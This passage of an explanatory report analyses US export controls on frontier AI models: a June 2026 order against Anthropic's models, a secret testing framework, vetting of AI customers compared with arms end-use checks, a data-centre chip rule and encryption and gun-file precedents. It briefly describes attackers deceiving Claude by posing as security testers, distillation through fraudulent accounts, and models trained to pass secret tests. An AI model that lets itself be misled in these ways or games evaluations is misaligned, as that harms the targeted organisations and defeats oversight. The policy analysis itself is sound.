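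Both depend on an export, or a similar transfer, of goods, software or "technology", which the 2018 Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A model's weights are probably technology. But Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item that these models were necessary for.

If the order had covered only weights, it would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them, but not to its customers. Rozenshtein warns that even this narrower order could have backfired by denying access to some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

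Controlling customers' access is legally much harder. Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. The model runs in a data centre and returns text, so she never receives the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive source code or controlled technology. The opinions are still on its website, and cloud companies have relied on them for years. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS said theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, and without a release there is no deemed export.

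The government's most promising response is to point to distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory could send Fable 5 a huge number of questions and use the replies to reproduce some of its abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. This is a good argument about what the current regulations cover, but it does not show that distillation is harmless, and Congress could restrict it directly.

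Individual answers might also count as technology. If Fable 5 wrote something that a foreign user needed to build a controlled hacking tool, sending her the answer could be an export in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, but it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, unless Anthropic's filters could not tell them from harmless ones. Lutnick's order restricted the models themselves and did not mention any category of answer.

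In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown treats it as a sign that BIS does not already have that power. It is some evidence of that, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The three advisory opinions are harder for the government to explain, because BIS wrote them. An agency may change its position, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

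### A worldwide order from a rule about named countries

The military-intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign national, including Canadians, Britons and foreign students in California. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide scope "without precedent".

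Commerce could respond that a narrower order would not have worked, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from Singapore, or pay someone else to open one, without Anthropic being able to tell. This argument has some merit, since diversion through third countries is a normal concern in export control. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service that an intelligence agency might find useful. Before accepting the argument, a court would probably ask why Anthropic could not have blocked the named countries and checked suspicious accounts elsewhere.

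Section 4817 does not have this country limit, but it requires an interagency and public notice process before officials identify an emerging technology. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler later said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He was describing is-informed letters in general, so his answer did not explain how the department could use section 4817 without the required process.

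The government could have tried sanctions law instead. The Treasury Department already bars companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so sanctions apply to services more clearly than export controls do. But the Harvard Law Review notes that the emergency powers statute behind most sanctions does not allow restrictions on "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may qualify.

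### The customer that sued

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claims that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the 2018 Act. The Next Web (2026) adds that the company signalled it would also seek an injunction.

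The claim about statutory authority mattered because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Someone suing over an ordinary regulation could argue that the agency had acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence, but Legion mostly had to argue that Commerce had no power to issue the order. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

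No judge ruled on any of this. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains open, and the government's short-lived order showed that an agency can switch off a model, get what it wants from the developer in a few weeks and restore access before a court decides whether it acted lawfully.

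### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a less restrictive arrangement. Under the executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

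It does not define a trusted partner or specify how long a model may stay with trusted partners before public release, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out. The 30 days come before that stage, so press reports of a 30-day wait for public release were misleading. The Brennan Center asks what happens if the 30 days run out while officials are still testing, or if they disagree with the developer about what needs fixing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

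OpenAI went through a version of this process before the framework existed. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said it had planned a wider launch but limited it at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The delay lasted less than two weeks, compared with an average of 62 days for BIS to process an export licence application in 2025.

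*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished its framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

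### Is this licensing?

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded in June that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the longest case for that view. In it, Adam Conner accepts that no single government step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they do, because the government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when the public can have the model. What happened to Anthropic gives other developers a reason not to object.

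The administration can correctly answer that a developer may still decline to take part without breaking the law, whereas exporting arms without a required licence is a crime. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he answered, according to S&P Global, that companies are now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer strays from the executive order's path. Participation is therefore not very voluntary, since Kessler can shut down a product and presented doing so as the alternative.

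Conner's description therefore seems broadly right for the summer of 2026, but the public evidence comes from two companies in one month, and officials may have used the framework differently since. The threat also depends on remote access counting as an export. If a court held that it does not, Commerce would lose its most direct way of punishing a company that refused, although the government could still use contracts and other forms of pressure.

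The largest developers may also not mind much. Just Security argues that close cooperation with the White House can help leading companies keep smaller competitors out, particularly if those companies help write the rules and choose the trusted partners. On this view, favouritism is as much a danger as excessive control. Conner gives the example of an administration that gives its own party, but not the other, access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but unpublished rules would make it hard to detect.

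### What an arms licence has that the AI version lacked

| Feature | Ordinary Commerce licence | June 2026 order | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | Control list with a code for each kind of item | None; Lutnick named two models | Classified tests decide which models count |
| Stated criteria | Published policies by item and destination | None published | None published |
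| Time limits | 30 days for other departments to respond, 90 days overall | "Until further notice" | Up to 30 days of government access; no stated limit on the trusted-partner stage |
| Review between agencies | State, Defense and Energy | None | NSA decides after consulting other agencies |
| Appeal | Within BIS, with little review by courts | No special procedure | No enforceable rights under the executive order |

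BIS could partly fix the problem of the missing list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that do not yet have their own entry. BIS already used this category in 2020 for software that automates the analysis of satellite images. A published entry would apply to every developer, so officials could not single out one company as easily.

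Writing the control-list entry would be difficult. The simplest measure is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer knows before release. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so a computing threshold would treat them identically even though one had far stronger safeguards. An entry based on what a model can do would be fairer, but someone has to test each model, and safeguards can change after the test. Officials may have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them. They could still publish the kinds of ability they test for and the result that triggers a restriction, much as they publish performance limits for chips without revealing what the government knows about foreign weapons.

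Criteria for withdrawing a model are easier to supply. Anthropic admits that every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Withdrawing models over any jailbreak would therefore ban them all, so officials need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still require and how easily others could find the technique. This is a sensible start, but these companies have an interest in scores that keep their products on sale, so a government agency or independent body would need to set the score at which a model must be withdrawn.

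Without criteria, developers have to guess whether a model will be approved. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, calling the approvals an "almost vibes-based system". An arms exporter can usually predict when officials will refuse a sale and avoid applying. A developer can't easily do the same if it learns the standard only after it has spent months training a model and released it.

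Nothing about AI prevents time limits on emergency orders. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately, with the suspension expiring after, say, 14 days unless they published their reasons and renewed it. For hosted models, emergency orders are the most valuable part of the June episode because a developer can comply the same day, but they are also the easiest part to abuse. A short deadline would preserve most of the benefit, since Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build its new filter and negotiate an agreement.

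There was no interagency review because the government used an is-informed letter, which doesn't require one for chips either. Officials facing an urgent threat may not have time to consult three departments first, but they could do so afterwards, within the same 14 days. Review would be useful only if the reviewers understood the technology, and the Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut a third of the staff at the main civilian cybersecurity agency, which helps design the tests.

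Arms licensing is a poor model for appeals. A company that BIS denies a license can appeal to the under secretary, Kessler, but he reports to Lutnick, who signed the Anthropic order. Courts review very little. Such limited review may be tolerable when an exporter loses one sale of rifles, but an order against a model can affect hundreds of millions of people outside the dispute. Conner wants judicial review, mandatory disclosure and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. The Senate proposal that stalled in September would have let developers challenge a blocked release in federal court.

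The First Amendment may require something similar. If judges decide that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a licence to provide them would resemble the film licences in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must prove its case, act within a short fixed period and get a prompt decision from a court. The June order met none of these conditions. National security might justify looser conditions, but probably not an indefinite ban without published reasons.

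Even with better procedures, individual licences would be a poor fit for a model with so many users. Lutnick demanded one for each export, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even if only two million foreign users had applied, BIS would have received about 65 times as many applications as it handled in 2025. A workable licence would have to cover the release of a model or a whole class of customers, and the developer would have to do most of the checking.

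## Can AI users be vetted the way arms buyers are?

Arms export licensing officers rely heavily on what foreign buyers put in writing, mainly in the end-use certificate, and governments sometimes send an inspector to check whether it is true. AI developers have started to check some of their customers too. Unlike a rifle maker, they can monitor customers after the sale, but they also have far more of them.

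### What an arms buyer signs

Suppose a foreign police force wants to buy 50 fully automatic rifles from an American manufacturer. The State Department classes these as significant military equipment and will not license the export until it has a completed *nontransfer and use certificate*, Form DSP-83. According to the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the form is signed by the manufacturer, the police force as end user, and the foreign consignee, who takes delivery. The police and the consignee promise not to re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the rifles outside the country or to anyone else without the department's written approval.

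The foreign government does not always have to sign the agreement, but if classified items are involved, the Department of State (2023) generally wants either a government representative's signature or a diplomatic note with the same assurances.

Other exporting countries require different documents. South Africa's *National Conventional Arms Control Act* (2002) requires someone authorised by the importing country's government to issue the certificate. It must give the end user's name and address, describe the items, their quantity and their use, and include a promise not to transfer them without South Africa's permission. The buyer's side must also promise to provide proof of delivery. For Britain's *End-user undertaking (EUU)*, a responsible official of the buying organisation must sign the form and attach a letter on the organisation's original headed paper. Digital signatures are not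 accepted.

Some countries also use import certificates, in which a trusted third party certifies that the end user intends to import a particular item in a particular quantity. The third party may be the importing government or a body such as a chamber of commerce, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

The paperwork is only part of the process. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how officials evaluate the end user, confirm delivery and then check that the buyer keeps its promises. For the 50 rifles, an embassy officer might ask the interior ministry whether it knows about the order and whether the force has enough officers to need that many. After delivery, an inspector could visit the armoury and compare serial numbers.

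The Small Arms Survey (2008), a research project in Geneva, considers licensing the exporting country's best opportunity to prevent diversion. Licensing happens before shipment, when officials can still refuse the export.

### What American inspectors find

The State Department checks commercial arms sales through a programme called Blue Lantern. According to *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, the law firm ST&R's summary of the programme's latest annual report, the department started checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. It closed more than 350 cases, 27% of them with an unfavourable finding.

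The most common reason for an unfavourable result was that the foreign party refused to cooperate (55 cases). In 29 cases, officials found damaging information about the party or considered it unreliable. In 20 cases, they could not confirm that the party had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that it existed. Five cases involved insecure storage. These counts add up to more than the number of unfavourable cases, so some cases presumably had more than one problem.

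The department picks many cases because something looks suspicious, and a buyer who refuses a visit may have nothing to hide, so the 27% failure rate is not the share of American arms exports that buyers divert. The rate was higher the year before, when more than a third of 341 closed cases were unfavourable, according to ST&R's *Defense export checks find continued problems*. The drop may reflect better behaviour by buyers or just a different choice of cases. Regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50%, but the region accounted for only 4% of the new checks.

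The Commerce Department's BIS made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the same fiscal year. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* shows that only 54 of them took place before a shipment. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the work. Even if every check had concerned a different one of the around 30,500 licence applications BIS handled in 2025, the checks would have covered about 6% of them.

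Officials may not act on a violation even after they find it. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the US government itself supplies to other governments (IANSA, *Post shipment controls of SALW*, 2022). GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and GAO found that the department could not show whether it had assessed most of the known incidents against the legal reporting criteria. Officials deciding on a new sale therefore lacked ready information about whether the buyer had kept its promises on earlier ones.

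### Forged papers and broken promises

Certificates fail mainly when someone forges one or when a real buyer signs one and then breaks the promise. In 2001 a UN panel investigating arms smuggling to Liberia, which was under an embargo, reported that brokers had used forged certificates from neighbouring Guinea that named its armed forces as the recipient. An exporter could have discovered the forgery by asking the Guinean government whether the certificate was real, through a contact the exporter had found itself.

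Switzerland exported about 225,000 hand grenades to the United Arab Emirates in 2003 and 2004, after the Emirates promised not to re-export them. In 2012, Swiss grenades turned up in Syria's civil war. A joint inquiry by the two governments concluded that the Emirates had given some to Jordan in 2004, and that they had reached Syria from there. Checking the buyer's identity would not have prevented this, because the Emirates had not misrepresented who it was. Switzerland responded by reserving a right to inspect weapons after delivery. Such an inspection might have exposed the gift before the grenades reached Syria.

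The Small Arms Survey describes a third problem, in which the buyer means to keep its promise but guards its weapons badly, and corrupt officials sell them to criminals or rebels.

Differences between countries make forged certificates harder to detect. UNIDIR's *A menu of options to enhance the common understanding* (2023) reports that evidence from diversion cases points to differences between national control systems. An officer who sees a certificate from an unfamiliar ministry may not know what a real one looks like. Common forms and a reliable way to contact the issuing office would help the officer spot a forgery, but they would not help if the issuing government itself lied.

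Diversion now also involves AI hardware. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China, using companies in Southeast Asia as middlemen to hide the real buyer. The charges are unproven, but they describe a familiar weakness, since a certificate from such a middleman would name the wrong end user.

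### How AI developers check their customers

For most AI users, the closest equivalent to an end-use certificate is a usage policy. A new customer agrees, usually by ticking a box, not to use the model for violence, weapons development or other banned purposes. The customer's government doesn't countersign the agreement, and the developer may know only the customer's email address.

Developers ask for more identification from customers who want more access. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some organisations to verify their identity before using its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation must supply a government-issued identity document, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. That limit makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts, but verification does not establish what the document's holder intends to do.

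*Trusted access* goes further by keeping a sensitive capability from the public and opening it to people who can show a legitimate need. OpenAI started such a programme for cybersecurity work in February 2026, and in April it said it was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 in June followed a similar approach. Security researchers and criminal hackers both need a model that will look for flaws in software, and their requests look the same, so it makes sense to check who is asking.

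Developers also restrict access by region. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions Anthropic does not serve. Arms exporters make similar ownership checks, and both kinds of check can miss owners who conceal their stakes.

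Some customers get around these barriers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. Some of the traffic came through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. This is diversion in the sense used in the arms trade, and regional blocking did not prevent it. But Anthropic could count the accounts and messages, whereas the Swiss government learned that its grenades had been diverted when they turned up in a war.

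### What a host can do after the sale

A developer that hosts its model can respond to customers' behaviour as well as their paperwork. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations after telling it that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences, which was in effect a false end-use statement. Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated, closed accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations.

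No arms exporter could have done that. A developer that hosts its own model can also take less drastic steps, such as limiting how many requests a new customer makes, blocking hacking questions while leaving everything else available, or suspending an account until its owner explains unusual activity. Because mistakes are easier to reverse, the developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence than an official would need to cancel an arms contract.

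Still, Anthropic acted only after the attackers had broken into a few of their targets. Monitoring shortens the period in which someone can misuse a model, but it does not guarantee that nobody gets hurt first. A single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm, and the user can keep that answer after the account is closed.

Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy much more than an armoury inspection intrudes on a police force's. A reviewer who reads someone's chatbot history may learn about their illness, marriage and politics, whereas an armoury inspector only counts rifles. Most people whose conversations get flagged will have done nothing wrong. Some will be novelists, and some will be frightened people asking about violence that someone else has threatened.

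Keeping records of users' prompts increases the privacy risk, but it also makes investigations possible. Anthropic kept Fable 5 data for 30 days, which gave it time to connect suspicious requests spread over several accounts. Some business customers want the developer to delete their prompts immediately because the prompts contain medical records or trade secrets. A developer that agrees has less data to leak or hand over in a lawsuit, but also less to search if it later discovers an attack.

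Identity documents collected for vetting can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained pictures of government identity documents that about 70,000 users had supplied for age checks, through a company that handled its customer support. An AI developer that required documents from a billion users would have to protect a far larger collection. The requirement would also exclude people who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

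People may also stop asking harmless questions. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell sharply after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programmes. Fear of surveillance is a plausible cause, though the timing does not prove it was the only one. People also reveal more about themselves to chatbots than they reveal by reading an encyclopaedia.

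A developer can limit the loss of privacy by having software look for warning signs first, showing reviewers only the relevant excerpts, and deleting data on a fixed schedule. But excerpts are harder to judge without their context, so making fewer mistakes requires some loss of privacy.

### The November rule on data centres

The US government has recently made data centres vet their customers too. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that old advisory opinions on remote access from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put rented computing power outside export controls. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent to a Chinese company without an export licence for the service.

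BIS narrowed that freedom on November 19, 2026. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into any data centre outside the United States that provides a significant amount of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

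This is an *end-use control*, so whether a chip needs a licence depends on what the buyer does with it. It also avoids the legal problem with the June order against Anthropic. The chips are the export and the rental is the use that triggers the licence requirement, so BIS does not have to argue that renting a computer is an export.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An earlier rule from BIS (2026) puts Nvidia's H200 chip below 21,000 units, so it would take more than 570 H200s to exceed that threshold. Suppose a customer with a Chinese parent rents 400 chips rated at 20,000 units each in one building and 300 more in another. The two groups come to 8 million and 6 million units, for a total of 14 million. According to Morrison Foerster, the operator has to count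 them together if it has linked the two sites so that they share work as a single system.

The rule also covers later changes. If a data centre bought its chips to serve a Brazilian bank and now wants to rent them to a Chinese laboratory, its owner or operator needs a licence before going over the threshold. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Johnson notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that BIS used a procedure that let it impose the rule before inviting comments. The rule is already in force, and the public can comment until January.

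The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters. They have to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even indirectly, so an operator would have to trace its customer's parent companies. Obvious signs of a Chinese parent could count as knowledge under export law.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products a shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. It does not consider them the same kind of security threat. The exception spares a lot of ordinary business, but it is hard to police. A customer could use the chips to run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night. To rely on the exception confidently, an operator would need to tell the two uses apart, and monitoring workloads closely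 may expose the customer's secrets.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. Singapore's government said it was consulting affected companies and did not condone using links to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

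It is too early to know whether the rule works, but it helps that few customers need this much computing power. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, renting 600 chips for a year costs more than $10 million. A company can reasonably spend a few weeks investigating a customer of that size.

### The logistics company with no visible owner

The foreign company in case C wants API access to a hosted model, supposedly to write logistics software, and no public record names its real owners.

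The November rule probably would not require a licence here. If the developer runs the model in the United States, it is not exporting chips. If it uses an overseas data centre, it is unclear whether answering API requests counts as providing computing power to the customer, but a logistics company is unlikely to need 570 chips. The rule would also depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which nobody knows.

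An end-use certificate would at least require the buyer to state what it is building, name its owners, and promise not to resell access or let anyone else use its account. The government of the country where the buyer is registered could countersign, but it may know no more about the owners than the developer does. Documents can also be forged, as the Guinean papers were, so the developer should confirm them through a contact that the buyer did not supply.

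The developer could then ask for bank references, tax records and a video tour of the office. If the buyer refuses to identify its owners, the developer should not provide anything sensitive. Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavorable Blue Lantern result, and a developer does not have to prove bad intentions before declining a customer.

The developer could offer the company a less capable model with a low request limit, rather than turn it away, and see whether the traffic looks like logistics. Questions about delivery routes and warehouse databases would fit. Thousands of requests in the same format for the model's reasoning on unrelated subjects would suggest that someone was copying the model, and attempts to break into other people's servers would justify closing the account that day.

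Resale is the hardest part of vetting because it hides who is sending the requests. The developer's contract could require the reseller to give each of its users a separate code and keep records of who they are. The developer could then block one abusive user without cutting off the rest, and demand the records only if it found serious abuse. A dishonest reseller could put all its customers under one code, but requests around the clock in six languages would look suspicious coming from a single user.

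### Screening a billion people

AI developers cannot vet every chatbot user this carefully. Suppose a developer has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are dangerous. Its automated screen catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, which would be impressive for any test of human intentions.

The screen flags 990 of the 1,000 dangerous users, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 users, or about a million people. Only about one in 1,000 flagged users is dangerous. The false alarms are more than 30 times the number of licence applications BIS handled in 2025.

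Hiring people to read the flagged conversations would help, and a large developer can afford it. At ten minutes each, a million flags would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 93 full-time reviewers for a year. Suppose the reviewers also recognise 99% of the dangerous users who reach them, and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones as dangerous.

| Who is checked | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged |
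|---|---|---|
| A billion users, by software | 990 | About 1 million |
| Those flagged users, by human reviewers | 980 | About 10,000 |
| 20,000 applicants for a sensitive capability, 20 of them dangerous | About 20 | About 20 |

About one in 11 people still flagged after review is dangerous. That rate could justify refusing certain requests or looking more closely at an account, but it would be poor grounds for sending police to all 11 homes. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers and software make unrelated mistakes, when a tired reviewer may well wrongly flag the same crime novelist's dialogue that the software did.

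The last row uses the original screen on a much smaller group, in which one applicant in 1,000 is dangerous instead of one user in a million. About half the flags are now right, because people with bad intentions make up a larger share of those who ask for a hacking tool than of those who ask for a recipe. The developer can interview all 40 flagged applicants, and an innocent one keeps his ordinary account while losing a few days' access to a special feature.

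The State Department's watch list contains about 295,000 names. In 2025, officials reviewed 173,514 matches between the list and the parties to export applications. They started Blue Lantern checks on just over 390 licences or applications, about one for every 445 matches. Even in the arms trade, officials screen many weak signals to find the few cases that warrant a visit.

Arms-style vetting is therefore practical for AI customers who want something unusual: a model with fewer safeguards against hacking, a very large volume of requests, the right to resell access, or hundreds of chips. There are thousands of these customers, perhaps tens of thousands, and most are organisations with an address and a reason to cooperate. For everyone else, a developer will do better to watch for dangerous requests than to investigate people in advance, because it can learn who a new user is from an identity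 card but not what they plan to do.

Identity checks could still be useful for ordinary users in one situation, after a developer closes an account over threats of violence. The developer has already identified a specific danger, and the main risk is that the person will return under another email address, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Asking for identification from people who appear to be returning after such a ban would affect a tiny fraction of users. The developer would have to keep some record of whom it had banned and let people correct mistakes, since some of those asked will be other people who share a name, a computer or a household with the banned person.

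## What happens when the controlled item is a file anyone can copy?

Vetting works only while people have to get the item from the supplier. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can get copies from each other. The US government has tried to control easily copied files before, first encryption software and then designs for 3D-printed guns.

### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition. The software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide from American intelligence.

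Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he did, even for the academic paper that explained the method. It exempted the paper only after he sued.

The case depended on the difference between source code, which programmers write and can read, and object code, the machine language into which a computer translates it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote for two of the three appeal judges that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. It was unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion, no court could review a refusal,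 and there was no deadline once officials had referred an application to the president.

The government argued that code is unlike a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that expression does not lose its protection just because it has some practical function. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it.

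Fletcher's decision was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its rules before it could do so. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it applied intermediate scrutiny, under which courts can uphold a rule that serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

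The new rules of January 2000 let people post encryption source code online without a review if they notified the government. BXA, as BIS was then called, told Bernstein's lawyers that the rules did not interfere with his plans. In October, a further rule in the Federal Register (2000) extended this treatment to free object code compiled from such source code. BIS dropped its controls on that object code in 2011. Its reason, quoted in Visual Compliance's *Publicly available mass market encryption software*, was that anyone can download public software without restriction. Under current BIS rules, public encryption source code is outside export control, and authors must notify the government only about non-standard cryptography.

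Besides the lawsuits, the change came about because American software companies had complained for years that foreign competitors were selling strong encryption to customers the American companies could not supply. The controls were also hard to defend because encryption protects ordinary people's bank details and messages, which is a more sympathetic use than files for making guns have.

### Files for a plastic pistol

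In May 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department ordered the company to take the files down while officials decided whether arms export rules covered them. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online elsewhere.

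The company sued in 2015, arguing that the order was a prior restraint. An appeals court refused to suspend the order in 2016 and did not decide whether the files were speech. The Trump administration settled the case in June 2018. It agreed to let the company publish and paid nearly $40,000 of its legal costs.

Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the settlement. A federal judge in Seattle blocked it on July 31, the day before the company planned to publish, and later ruled that the State Department had lifted its control without adequate reasons. When the administration moved most civilian guns to the Commerce Department's list in 2020, states sued again, and a different judge in Seattle kept the files under the State Department's rules. An appeals court overturned that order in 2021 because Congress had barred judges from reviewing such decisions. The files have been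 under the Commerce Department's rules since May 26, 2021.

According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, a file for producing a gun or its frame or receiver stays under export control after someone posts it online if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A drawing that someone would first have to convert does not meet that description.

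In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed under the state's public nuisance and negligence laws. In November the state made it a crime to distribute files for printing guns to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The company now screens visitors to its website and refuses the files to people outside the United States and to people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

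Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the New Jersey law and lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous appeals court that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal commentary, describes her approach as a new five-factor test. A court has to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

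Krause ruled against the company because its complaint never explained what the files were or what they expressed, and the company had declined a chance to add those details. She did not decide that gun files fail this test. The company has now asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The justices have not said whether they will hear the case.

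### Why publication ends export control

The gun-file rule is an exception to the general rule that Commerce's export regulations do not cover published, unclassified software or technology. Under the general rule, reproduced by LegalFix, such material is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This can be through a library, an open conference or a website. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024), in its section on fundamental research, also exempts research results that the researchers intend to publish. These exemptions protect open science, and requiring a license to export a book would achieve little when any foreigner can order it.

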